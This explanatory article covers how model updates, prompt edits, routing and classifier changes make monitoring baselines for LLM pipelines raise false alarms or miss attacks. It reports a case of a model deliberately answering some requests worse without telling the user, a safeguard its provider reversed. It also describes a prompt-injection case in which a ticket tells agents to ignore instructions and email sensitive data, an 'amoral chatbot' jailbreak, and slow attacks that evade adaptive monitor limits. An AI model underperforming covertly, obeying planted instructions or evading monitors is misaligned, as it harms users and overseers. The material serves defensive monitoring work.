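# How model updates disturb the baselines used to monitor LLM pipelines

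## What a monitoring baseline is and how a model update breaks it

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text in response to text. Businesses usually build it into an LLM pipeline, which is software that combines one or more model calls with prompts, tools, document retrieval and routing. Many pipelines call a hosted model, which a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google runs on its own machines and makes available to other programs through an API. The customer can send text and receive text, but cannot inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) or the software that runs it.

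Operators monitor LLM pipelines for manipulation, meaning deliberate steering by an attacker. One method, borrowed from factory quality control, is to record a baseline of how the system behaves while it appears healthy, then raise an alarm when later behaviour departs from it. This works as long as the system changes only when somebody tampers with it. But providers also replace and adjust hosted models, sometimes without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes dozens of unexplained shifts across hundreds of API endpoints. After such a change, the monitor keeps comparing new behaviour against the baseline of a system that no longer exists.

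### A support agent and its attackers

Suppose a software company uses a pipeline to answer customers' support tickets. When a ticket arrives, the pipeline retrieves help articles and earlier tickets that seem relevant, adds them and the ticket to a prompt with the company's instructions, and sends the prompt to a hosted model. The model returns either a reply for the customer or a request to use a tool, such as looking up an account, issuing a refund or sending an email. If the model requests a tool, the pipeline runs it, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating these steps until the model writes a final reply. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides this kind of workflow into eight stages, from the user's prompt to the delivered response. Text from outside the company can enter at several of these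 stages, through the ticket, a retrieved document or a tool's output.

Each of those entrances is open to prompt injection, in which an attacker writes instructions where the pipeline expects data. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes a test on a system similar to the support agent here. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, added a line to a ticket in ServiceNow, a platform for business workflows, telling any AI agent that read it to ignore its instructions and email him sensitive data from someone else's ticket. An agent with a job as simple as sorting tickets then called on other agents, one that could read customer records and one that could send email, and together they carried out the request. ServiceNow replied that the system was operating as designed, but it updated its documentation and warned customers. Prompt injection was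 still a problem in September 2026, when Poireault reported in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that a set of weaknesses named "SalesBleed" had let attackers use it to access customer records.

Costello's planted line triggered what AdExchanger calls normal-looking bot behaviour. Such behaviour is hard to spot because the agent reads tickets, looks up accounts and sends emails every day. A monitor therefore tracks signals, which are measurable quantities in the pipeline's behaviour that can be compared over time. These include response length, the share of requests the model refuses, and the number and order of tool calls per ticket. A hijacked support agent might send an email after a ticket that only needed sorting, look up an account unrelated to the sender, or write an unusually long reply because it contains another customer's records. Zhang and colleagues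 also recommend logging where each retrieved document came from and whether a tool's output has the expected fields and data types, because an imperative sentence in a true-or-false field is unlikely to be innocent.

### Baseline, threshold and alarm

A baseline is the distribution of a signal recorded while the operator believes the system is running normally. A threshold is the value beyond which the monitor raises an alarm. The standard way to set thresholds from a baseline is a control chart, which places limits *k* standard deviations above and below the signal's mean over a reference window. A smaller *k* makes the monitor more sensitive but raises the false alarm rate, the share of normal cases that trigger an alarm. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) applies this method to groups of AI agents.

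Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, gives the general form. The monitor computes a detection statistic from all the observations so far and raises an alarm the first time that statistic exceeds a threshold *b*, which the operator chooses to control false alarms "under a reference regime". So a false alarm rate calculated in March holds afterwards only if the pipeline still behaves as it did in March. Even then, some alarms will be false, because the operator chose a threshold that allows for them. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, a framework for managing AI agents in banks, therefore treat the threshold of their drift monitor as a false-positive budget for human review, and do not take a single crossing as proof of trouble.

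Published detectors usually come with a different figure, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the detector scores a random abnormal case above a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC summarises how well a signal separates two populations across every possible threshold, but it does not show whether the threshold in use is well placed or take into account how rare attacks are. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how much the rarity of attacks matters. One of their detectors had an AUC of 0.879 on a benchmark of synthetic agent sessions, but it would produce 12.2 false alerts for every true one if two in every hundred sessions were attacks.

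### An alarm without a cause

Suppose the support agent's replies grow longer and the monitor raises an alarm. The alarm shows that behaviour differs from the baseline, but not why. An attacker may have found a way in, but a new model version, an edited prompt or a change in routing can also lengthen replies. Statisticians call this confounding, where different causes can produce the same observation and the observation alone cannot separate them. Xie's list of where drift can arise in a deployed system includes prompts, the model, the retrieval system, tools, user feedback and adversarial use. Work on attack detection tends to start from a shorter list. *TraceAegis* (2025), which presents a detector for LLM agents, names user prompts and tool responses as the two primary sources of anomalies and does not include changes in the model itself among them.

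In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) use one test to detect both model updates and prompt injection. Their method measures simple features of a model's output, such as word count and sentiment, and applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole distribution of a feature in two samples. Citing earlier findings that GPT-4's behaviour had changed between two releases, they proposed the test as a way to notice that a provider had altered a model. To try it on prompt injection, they had Meta's Llama 3 70B write 3,000 fictional book reviews under an ordinary system prompt, 3,000 more with an added line telling the model it was dark and sad, and another 3,000 with a line telling it the opposite, then compared the sentiment of the three sets. This versatility is useful for research on detection, but an operator who sees the sentiment of replies shift cannot tell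 from the test whether the model was updated or a prompt was injected.

An operator can't always find out from the provider's API which model version is running. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers of hosted models rarely expose version identifiers or detailed update notices, which makes the cause of observed drift hard to establish.

### Two errors, with invented numbers

An outdated baseline can cause false alarms or missed attacks, and the two failures look different to the operator, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the support agent's replies have a mean length of 400 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) and a standard deviation of 80, and that lengths follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The operator worries about replies that leak other customers' records, so the monitor uses only an upper limit, set three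 standard deviations above the mean, at 400 + 3 × 80 = 640 tokens. About 0.13% of a normal distribution lies above that limit, so the monitor raises about 13 false alarms per 10,000 ordinary replies. If an attack adds 240 tokens to each reply it affects, those replies average 640 tokens, which is exactly the limit, so the monitor catches half of them.

The provider then updates the model, and its replies get longer, with a mean of 480 tokens and a standard deviation of 100. The threshold is now (640 − 480) / 100 = 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the update alone raises false alarms from 13 to about 550 per 10,000 ordinary replies.

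Suppose the update had instead made the model terser, with a mean of 320 tokens and a standard deviation of 60. Attacked replies would then average 320 + 240 = 560 tokens, and a reply would have to be (640 − 560) / 60 = 1.33 standard deviations longer than that to cross the threshold. About 9% would be, so the unchanged monitor would miss the same attack about 91% of the time.

| Model (invented figures) | Mean length | Standard deviation | False alarms per 10,000 normal replies | Attacks caught at 640 tokens | AUC |
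|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 400 | 80 | 13 | 50% | 0.983 |
| After an update to longer replies | 480 | 100 | about 550 | 79% | 0.955 |
| After an update to shorter replies | 320 | 60 | fewer than 1 | 9% | 0.998 |

In the last column, the AUC is higher for the terser model because lengths vary less and the extra 240 tokens stand out more. A threshold recalculated for that model, 320 + 3 × 60 = 500 tokens, would catch about 84% of the attacks. With the old threshold the monitor is nearly useless, but an operator who judged it by its AUC would conclude that the update had improved it.

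Narayanan and Nagaraj describe the same two outcomes when a monitor keeps its old baseline after a model update: "spurious drift alarms" or, worse, "a false sense of coverage". The second is worse because the operator is less likely to notice it. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 tickets carry the attack. Before the update, the monitor raises about 18 alarms, 5 of them true. With the chattier model it raises about 555, and somebody will complain by the end of the day. With the terser model it raises about one, and the nearly empty queue looks the same as it would if the attacks had stopped. Even a healthy monitor should raise a few false alarms, so their absence could be a clue, but the operator would have to be looking for it.

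*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines this condition as one in which a system is failing but every deployed measurement returns a value it could equally have returned if the system were healthy. Of 36 verifiable public incidents that Bajaj collected from court documents, regulatory filings and postmortems, 53% were silent in this sense. The sample is small, and one researcher assembled it. It also covers many kinds of failure, so it doesn't give a rate for outdated baselines. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that a missed failure will become apparent on its own.

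Abbasi and colleagues showed that real detectors can fail in both directions, although they changed the domain and its tools rather than the model. One of their detectors converts each step of an agent's session into a numerical vector and scores the sequence. On familiar domains, it raised false alarms on 0.1% of sessions and caught about 80% of the hijacked ones. They then trained it on four domains and tested it on a fifth, keeping the threshold set in training. The false alarm rate rose to between 4.6% and 10.6% in medical, coding and web sessions, and the share of hijacked sessions it caught fell to 34.5% in banking and 62% in email. Its AUC stayed above 0.9 in all five domains, so, as in the invented example, the detector still ranked sessions well but the old threshold no longer suited the scores. There is little reason to expect a threshold to hold up better when the model changes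 instead.

Recomputing a baseline's limits from recent behaviour reduces false alarms but can hide a slow attack. Helm and colleagues tested this in a simulation where agents learned from one another while some of the facts they used kept changing. Fixed limits repeatedly raised alarms at legitimate learning, while limits recomputed over the last 200 steps mostly did not. The recomputed limits also triggered an alarm when one agent shifted to answering with a planted phrase over 10 steps. When the shift took 800 steps, it largely escaped detection because the limits drifted along with it, and the other agents' accuracy sank slowly and stayed low. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off. In the support pipeline, a baseline that updates itself would absorb the new model's behaviour along with that of any attacker active at the time.

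### Changed requests and ordinary noise

Two other things can move a signal even when the model hasn't changed and no one is attacking. The first is a change in what users ask. If the company launches a complicated product, tickets get longer and harder, and so do the replies, even though the model is the same. Zhang and colleagues and Bajaj both list shifts in users' inputs separately from updates by the provider, a distinction that matters because the two call for different responses. Zhang and colleagues call for recalibration after a vendor's update, whereas a surge in one kind of request may have a business explanation or may be an attacker's work. A fixed threshold of 640 tokens can't distinguish an update from a shift in inputs, but a test that holds the inputs constant can. *Who Drifted* (2026) applies this idea to pipelines in which one model grades the output of another. It uses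 a fixed set of human-graded items that doesn't depend on what users send, so if the grading model's scores on those items move, the grading model has changed.

The second is the noise floor, the variation between repeated runs when nothing has changed. A hosted model can answer the same ticket twice in different words and at different lengths. Setting its temperature (the control for randomness in its choice of words) to zero reduces this variation but may not eliminate it. To measure a noise floor, Dima and colleagues split the output of each of five OpenAI models into halves of 11,000 texts and compared the halves on how well an older model, GPT-2, could predict them. Their test statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, was 0.008 to 0.015 for halves from the same model and 0.183 to 0.516 for different models. A difference well above the floor means something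 has changed, but a difference near it may be noise or a small change. When they replaced 1% of one model's 22,000 texts with another's, the test did not detect the change.

The floor also depends on how many responses the monitor pools. In the invented example, a single reply of 480 tokens is unremarkable because it is only one standard deviation above the old mean. The standard error of an average over 100 replies is 80 / √100 = 8 tokens, so an average of 480 is ten standard errors above the old mean, too far to plausibly attribute to chance. Averages are therefore good for detecting a change that affects every response, whether it comes from the model or the users, but poor for detecting a rare attack. If one ticket in a thousand carries the injection, the extra 240 tokens raise the mean by about a quarter of a token.

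## How provider updates, prompt edits and routing changes alter a pipeline's outputs

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what model providers and hosting companies disclose, sorts the changes that can alter a deployed model's behaviour into three layers. The model layer is the weights, which change through further training, distillation (training one model to imitate another) or quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision). The system layer is what surrounds the weights, including system prompts, safety classifiers, retrieval, tools, routing policies and limits on computation per request. The surface layer covers differences between a provider's chat app and its API, and switches from one model to another mid-session.

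Abraham and Bucknall call a change a silent update if the provider does not link it to a named version and an effective date. An undisclosed change to a safety classifier therefore counts, even if the model's weights stay the same. Abraham and Bucknall apply the layers to providers, but an operator's own prompts, documents and tools also fit in the system layer.

How a change shows up in the monitored signals depends on how it reaches the traffic. If it applies to every request at once, the signal shifts abruptly. If it accumulates, as when a help centre gains a few articles a day, the signal drifts gradually. If it affects only some requests, the responses become a mixture of two populations, with most looking as they did before and the rest looking different.

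| Change | Layer | Who makes it | What the operator can see | Expected trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights behind an alias | Model | Provider | Release notes, if there are any | Step, or a mixture during a staged rollout |
| Quantization | Model | Provider or hosting company | Usually nothing | Small step |
| Provider's system prompt | System | Provider | Usually nothing | Step |
| Provider's safety classifier | System | Provider or hosting company | Sometimes a refusal code | Mixture |
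| Serving software | System | Provider or hosting company | Usually nothing | Small step, or a mixture if only some machines change |
| Operator's prompt | System | Operator's staff | Everything, if staff record the edit | Step in the calls that use the prompt |
| Retrieval and tools | System | Operator's staff or outside vendors | Its own documents and code, but rarely a vendor's | Slope or step |
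| Routing | System, or surface if it happens mid-session | Provider or operator | The operator's own routing log, and the provider's choice if the response names the model | Mixture with changing proportions |

### Changes to the weights and how they run

An alias is a model name that the provider can point at a newer version. DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, kept the name deepseek-chat for nineteen months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases, by Abraham and Bucknall's count. The outputs of a pipeline that called that name could have changed abruptly at each release, on a date that DeepSeek chose. New weights can affect everything a model does, so reply length, refusals and tool choice may all change at once.

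Quantization rounds a model's weights to save memory. Without any new training, this slightly alters the model's calculations and sometimes its choice of words. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the precision at which it ran each model. It served OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b in a compact format called MXFP4, while Groq served the same weights at an undisclosed precision. Two hosts can therefore sell a model under the same name and return different text, and an operator who switches hosts for a better price may see a sudden shift in the monitored signals.

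The software that runs a model's weights can also affect its outputs. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, ran small models on one desktop computer at temperature zero and still listed the serving software version, model build and hardware state as things that could change the outputs. A routine upgrade to the serving software may cause a step change too small to rise above the noise floor, but faults in such software have caused much larger ones.

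### Prompts and filters on the provider's side

Providers often put their own instructions in front of a user's message. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two models released in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports that they handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. Anthropic largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat app. That update would not affect a pipeline that calls the same weights through the API with its own system prompt. An operator who checks a suspicious reply by running its prompt in the chat app is therefore testing a different system.

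A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that reads requests or replies and blocks some of them. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not, according to Abraham and Bucknall. A company that moved its support agent from OpenAI's API to Azure might see more refusals even though the model hadn't changed. Because the filter doesn't affect most requests, the average reply may barely change while a small group of replies changes completely.

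Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that when a closed model starts behaving differently under the same name, they cannot tell from the outside whether the provider changed the model or something around it.

### A prompt edit that helped one task and harmed another

Prompt edits are the easiest changes for an operator to trace, if someone records them. Staff can edit a prompt in a minute without changing the model's name or version. Narayanan and Nagaraj warn that if staff edit the prompt outside the company's change-control process, an agent's purpose can shift without triggering a review.

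Commey's experiment shows how much an innocuous prompt edit can change a model's outputs. It used two small models with downloadable weights, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, on three tasks of 30 cases each. In the extraction task, the model had to return facts from a text as JSON, a structured data format, with nothing around it. In the retrieval task, it had to answer from supplied documents and cite them. In the instruction task, it had to follow requirements such as a set number of bullet points, and refuse when it should. Simple programs checked each answer, and a case passed only if the answer met every check.

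Commey ran each case with a minimal prompt and with four others meant to improve on it. The smallest edit, a short wrapper telling the model to follow instructions, changed almost nothing. Of the other three, one added generic rules to the user's prompt, one replaced the system prompt with a fuller one, and one gave general guidance written to avoid conflicting with the task's requirements.

| Cases passed, out of 30 | Minimal prompt | Generic rules added | Fuller system prompt | Non-conflicting guidance |
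|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3, retrieval | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, retrieval | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

With the generic rules, Qwen's passes on retrieval fell from 26 to 9, while its passes on extraction rose from 4 to 22. The same rules slightly helped Llama on retrieval. Both models passed fewer retrieval cases even with the guidance written to avoid conflicts, though Llama's drop from 19 to 16 could easily be chance. Qwen's drop to 9 under the generic rules is harder to attribute to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals for the two pass rates, 70–95% and 17–48%, do not overlap.

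A single overall score can hide large changes in individual tasks. Across all tasks, Qwen passed 50 of 90 cases with the minimal prompt and 48 of 90 with the generic rules. A dashboard showing only the average would have dropped by about two percentage points, even though performance collapsed on one task and recovered on another.

Commey's numbers are not reliable estimates for a production system. Commey ran each case once per prompt, generated many of the cases from templates, and designed the prompts and tests alone. The retrieval checks looked for citation markers and expected words, but did not test whether the documents supported each claim. Much of the gain on extraction arose because the minimal prompt was so bare that the models often wrapped their JSON in formatting or explanations. Larger hosted models may also react less to prompt edits. But the experiment shows that an edit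 can improve some steps of a pipeline and worsen others, so a monitor needs a separate baseline for each step that uses the edited prompt.

### Changes in documents and tools

A model's input can also change even if nobody has changed the prompt or the weights. In a pipeline with retrieval, part of the input comes from a document store. If the software company adds two hundred help articles over a month, the support agent finds more to quote, and its replies get slightly longer each week. If the company instead rebuilds the search index overnight, the agent may start retrieving different articles for the same ticket, causing a sudden shift in the monitored signals.

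Changes to tools have similar effects. If the vendor of the customer database adds a field to its responses, every prompt containing an account record gets longer. If the vendor renames a field, the agent may call the tool again because the first result looked incomplete, which raises the number of tool calls per ticket sharply. Narayanan and Nagaraj include external API responses, document collections and the outputs of other agents among the inputs that nobody can hold constant when registering an agent for review. An operator can record its own documents and tool code, but it often learns of a vendor's change from the effects. If the baseline is built on tool calls, a burst of account lookups caused by a renamed field could look like an attacker searching customer records.

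### Routing and the mixture formula

Routing is the choice of which model answers a request. An operator might send easy tickets to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one, and a provider can make a similar choice behind a single model name. Abraham and Bucknall could not measure providers' routing because no provider in their sample disclosed in its API responses how it routed requests.

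Two models with stable behaviour can produce an unstable average. Let *p* be the share of replies from the second model, *m*₁ and *m*₂ the two models' mean lengths, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ their standard deviations. Then, for all replies together:

mean = (1 − *p*) × *m*₁ + *p* × *m*₂

variance = (1 − *p*) × *s*₁² + *p* × *s*₂² + *p* × (1 − *p*) × (*m*₂ − *m*₁)²

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The first two terms of the variance measure the spread within each model's replies, and the last measures the spread from mixing two models with different means.

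Suppose the support agent's usual model averages 400 tokens, its model for hard tickets averages 700, and both have a standard deviation of 80. If 5% of tickets go to the second model, the overall mean is 415 and the standard deviation is √(6,400 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 90,000), or about 103. If the share rises to 20%, the mean becomes 460 and the standard deviation about 144. A monitor that tracks the average would raise an alarm even though neither model has changed.

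Pooling the two models also makes the threshold unreliable. An upper limit three standard deviations above the mean, set when the second model's share was 5%, would be about 725 tokens. A normal distribution would produce 13 false alarms per 10,000 replies at that limit. The pooled distribution has a second peak, so it would produce about 190, nearly all of them ordinary replies from the second model. If that model's share rose to 20%, the same limit would produce about 755 false alarms per 10,000 replies.

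Recalculating the limit for the new mixture would raise it to about 893 tokens and reduce the alarms. But fewer than one in a thousand attacked replies from the usual model, which average 640 tokens, would exceed it. Separate limits of 640 tokens for the usual model and 940 for the other would catch half of the attacked replies from each, but this requires a record of which model answered each ticket.

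A staged rollout is a mixture in which *p* rises from 0 to 1. If a provider gradually replaced the 400-token model with the 700-token one, the mean would rise from 400 to 700, while the standard deviation would rise from 80 to 170 at the halfway point, then fall back to 80. A single model whose replies slowly lengthened would produce the same rise in the mean without the temporary rise in the standard deviation, so plotting both helps distinguish the two cases. The temporary rise is easy to see here only because the models differ so much. For models 50 tokens apart, the standard deviation would peak at about 84, which an operator could easily overlook.

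### How Claude Fable 5 sent some requests to a weaker model

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with this kind of routing built in. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricted to selected partners, but has additional safety classifiers. Anthropic said in its launch post that when a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, its next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead, and the user would be notified each time. Anthropic had tuned the classifiers cautiously, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but it put the share of affected sessions below 5%.

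One safeguard in Fable 5 was designed to weaken answers without notifying the customer. It targeted requests that could help develop frontier language models, such as work on large-scale training infrastructure. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 would "not fall back to a different model" for these requests. It would answer them less effectively, through methods such as modified prompts or steering vectors, which alter a model's internal calculations as it runs. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). An affected customer would have received an ordinary-looking answer, with no refusal or change of model to explain why it was worse.

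Anthropic reversed the policy within two days, after an outcry from researchers and developers. According to the system card's changelog for June 11, the safeguard now triggers a fallback to an Opus model, as the other safeguards do. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation to developers. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it, whereas an invisible one could be targeted more narrowly and released sooner with few false positives. The company called its choice of an invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

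The visible routing also kept changing. On June 12, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend both models for all users. A pipeline with an automatic backup would have moved all its Fable traffic to another model at once, causing a step change in its outputs. When Anthropic restored access on July 1, Fable 5 had a new classifier designed to block a reported way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) warned that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and send them to Opus 4.8.

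An August update had the opposite effect. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. By then, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback model for biology requests. For a pipeline that handled biology questions, *p* in the mixture formula fell sharply, and *m*₂ and *s*₂ now described a different model. The date of the change depended on where the pipeline ran. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the new classifier reached Anthropic's own platforms on August 6, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow.

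The fallback rate depends on the work, so the overall figure of 5% is a poor guide to any one pipeline. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the system card reports fallbacks in 20.9% of trials. Fable 5 scored 84.3% there, between Opus 4.8 at 82.7% and Mythos 5 at 88%, and a reader who saw only that score could not tell that two models produced it.

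How an operator counts refusals can matter even more. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked ones, and at 55.56% when blocked questions counted as failures.

When a request is blocked, Anthropic's apps automatically switch to the Opus model, display a notice and stay on that model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. The API returns a refusal unless the developer has turned on fallback. Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback* explains that this refusal arrives as a normal response, not an error, so a monitor that counts only errors will miss it. If the classifier acts before the model has written anything, the reply is empty. If 3% of the support agent's replies came back empty, the mean length would fall only from 400 to 388 tokens, but the standard deviation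 would rise from 80 to about 104.

Anthropic gives the same label to classifier blocks and the model's own refusals, though a separate category field identifies which classifier acted. A new classifier could therefore raise the measured refusal rate even if the model itself were no more likely to refuse.

A developer who turns on fallback can name the replacement models or let Anthropic choose one for each type of refusal. The second option is less work, but Anthropic's recommendations may change while the developer's code stays the same. In both cases the response names the model that answered. After a fallback, the API may send later turns of that conversation straight to the replacement for about an hour, so one flagged message can change a run of replies. Those later turns lack the usual marker of a switch, but the response still names the model and lists the attempts. *Fallbacks*, the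 UK AI Security Institute's guide to its testing software, notes that the software's fallback option has no effect when the same models run on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds.

Text from an attacker can also change the routing. According to the help page for Anthropic's apps, the classifiers review everything the model reads, including files and search results, so content that the user did not type can trigger a switch. If the API's classifiers read retrieved text in the same way, a ticket or help article containing a fragment of malware could switch the support agent to a weaker model. A rise in fallbacks might then come from an attack, a retuned classifier or a new customer in the security business. Anthropic also lets two models released after Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, fall back to Opus 4.8 on some cybersecurity requests.

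### When the monitor's own models change

Some monitors use models to calculate their signals, and those models can change too. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Narayanan and Nagaraj's drift monitor converts agents' written reasoning into vectors and measures how far they lie from an approved baseline. If an operator rents the embedding model and the provider replaces it, the new vectors are not comparable with the stored ones. The software crashes if the new vectors have a different length, which at least exposes the problem, but otherwise it calculates a meaningless distance.

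Re-embedding the archived texts with the new model makes the vectors comparable again, but the old threshold may still be wrong. Suppose ordinary replies used to lie 0.20 from the baseline on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the threshold was three standard deviations above that, at 0.29. If the new model places the same replies 0.26 away on average with the same spread, the threshold is only one standard deviation above the mean, and about 16% of ordinary replies will cross it even though the pipeline has not changed.

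An LLM judge, a model that grades another model's output, can drift in the same way. A stricter judge will flag more replies, and a more lenient one will let more attacks through. A judge can also start refusing to answer. Many judge prompts ask for a few sentences of reasoning before the verdict, and Anthropic's developer page lists a "reasoning" field in the output as a common trigger for one of its classifiers. Another classifier looks for cybersecurity content, which a judge that screens for attacks is bound to read. Refusals could therefore cluster on the cases the monitor is meant to catch, and if the monitor's software treats a missing verdict as a pass, those cases will go through unexamined.

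A change in a monitoring model should shift every score that depends on it, in every pipeline it watches, but leave token counts and tool-call logs unchanged. The operator can avoid surprise updates by running a monitoring model with downloadable weights on its own machines. GPT-2, which Dima and colleagues used to score texts, has downloadable weights, so an operator can keep a copy and use it for as long as the monitor runs.

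## Documented behaviour changes in hosted models since GPT-4 in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and a second version in June. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the two versions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by giving them the same questions. They did the same with the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, a cheaper model. They set the temperature to 0.1 to limit random variation and added no system prompt of their own. The table shows five of their eight tasks. In one, the model had to count the "happy" numbers in a range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.

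| Task | Questions | Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | 1,000 | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting happy numbers | 500 | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions | 100 | Answered directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Opinion survey | 1,506 | Answered | 97.6% | 22.1% | Nearly all | Nearly all |
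| Easy programming problems | 50 | Code ran as returned and passed its tests | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |

Most of these differences are too large to be due to chance, though GPT-3.5's rise from 2 to 8 sensitive questions answered out of 100 might be. Chen and colleagues also ran the opinion survey twice on each version of GPT-3.5 to measure random variation. The two runs disagreed on 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for June, whereas 27% of answers differed between the versions.

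Chen and colleagues suspected that many of GPT-4's changes came from a decline in how well it followed instructions. They tested this with simple instructions that needed no special knowledge. When they asked for a yes or no in square brackets, the March version complied 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%. The June version still used the brackets but capitalised the first letter of the answer, which counted as a failure. Its decline on another instruction is harder to attribute to strict scoring. When told not to apologise or mention being an AI, GPT-4 complied on 74% of sensitive questions in March and 19% in June.

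### Why the prime-number figures changed

The first version of the paper reported a much larger drop in accuracy at identifying prime numbers, from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. All 500 numbers in that test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero. Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and the scores became 84.0% for March and 51.1% for June.

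| GPT-4 version | Primes correct, out of 500 | Composites correct, out of 500 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 488 | 352 | 84.0% |
| June | 12 | 499 | 51.1% |

The June counts follow from the revised paper's breakdown of answers. The March counts assume that the model again got 488 primes right, so it must have got 352 composites right to reach the total. The June version called almost every number composite, so it was right about half the time, as random guessing would be.

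In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out the flaw in the original test. They ran their own test on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, and excluded any with a factor below 30 so that the last digit wouldn't show that a number was composite. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime", and the June version nearly always answered "composite". They concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the default guess had changed.

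The March version's better score on Chen and colleagues' composite numbers may come from easy clues such as the last digit. About two thirds of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5, close to the 70% that the March version seems to have got right. Chen and colleagues gave its reasoning more credit after reading eight of its worked answers and finding the logic mostly sound and the conclusion right in seven. They also found that asking it to think step by step raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but made almost no difference to the June version. However, one of the answers they quote lists the possible divisors of 19,997 and states that none of them works, without showing any division.

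### Changed behaviour and lost capability

Narayanan and Kapoor objected more broadly that readers had mistaken a change in behaviour for a loss of capability. Capability is what a model can do with the right prompt, and behaviour is what it does with the prompt it gets. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, a long first stage that is too expensive to repeat. Its behaviour depends heavily on fine-tuning, which is cheaper and which providers do regularly. The June version could therefore behave very differently without having lost any capabilities.

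The programming results support Narayanan and Kapoor, who complained that the paper had not checked whether the code was correct. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which make it display neatly in a chat window but cause an error if software runs the reply unedited. In the revised paper, which tested the code with the extra text removed, the June version passed 70% of the problems, against 52% for the March version. GPT-4 had become better at programming, but the success rate of a pipeline that ran its replies directly would have fallen to 10%.

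A monitor's signals move whether a model has become worse at a task or has only changed how it presents its answers. On the prime-number questions, GPT-4's average reply shrank from 638.3 characters to 3.9 because the June version gave an answer without showing its working. A monitor with a minimum reply length would have flagged nearly every reply in either case. GPT-4's replies to sensitive questions shrank from over 600 characters to about 140, partly because it refused in one sentence instead of a paragraph. GPT-3.5's replies on primes grew by about 22% over the same period, so the direction of the change depended on the model.

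The update also changed how often one kind of attack succeeded. Chen and colleagues repeated the sensitive questions with a popular jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's restrictions) that told the model to act as an amoral chatbot. GPT-4 answered 78% of them in March and 31% in June. An operator who estimated the number of attacks from the number of forbidden answers would have concluded that attacks fell by 60%, even if attackers sent as many as before.

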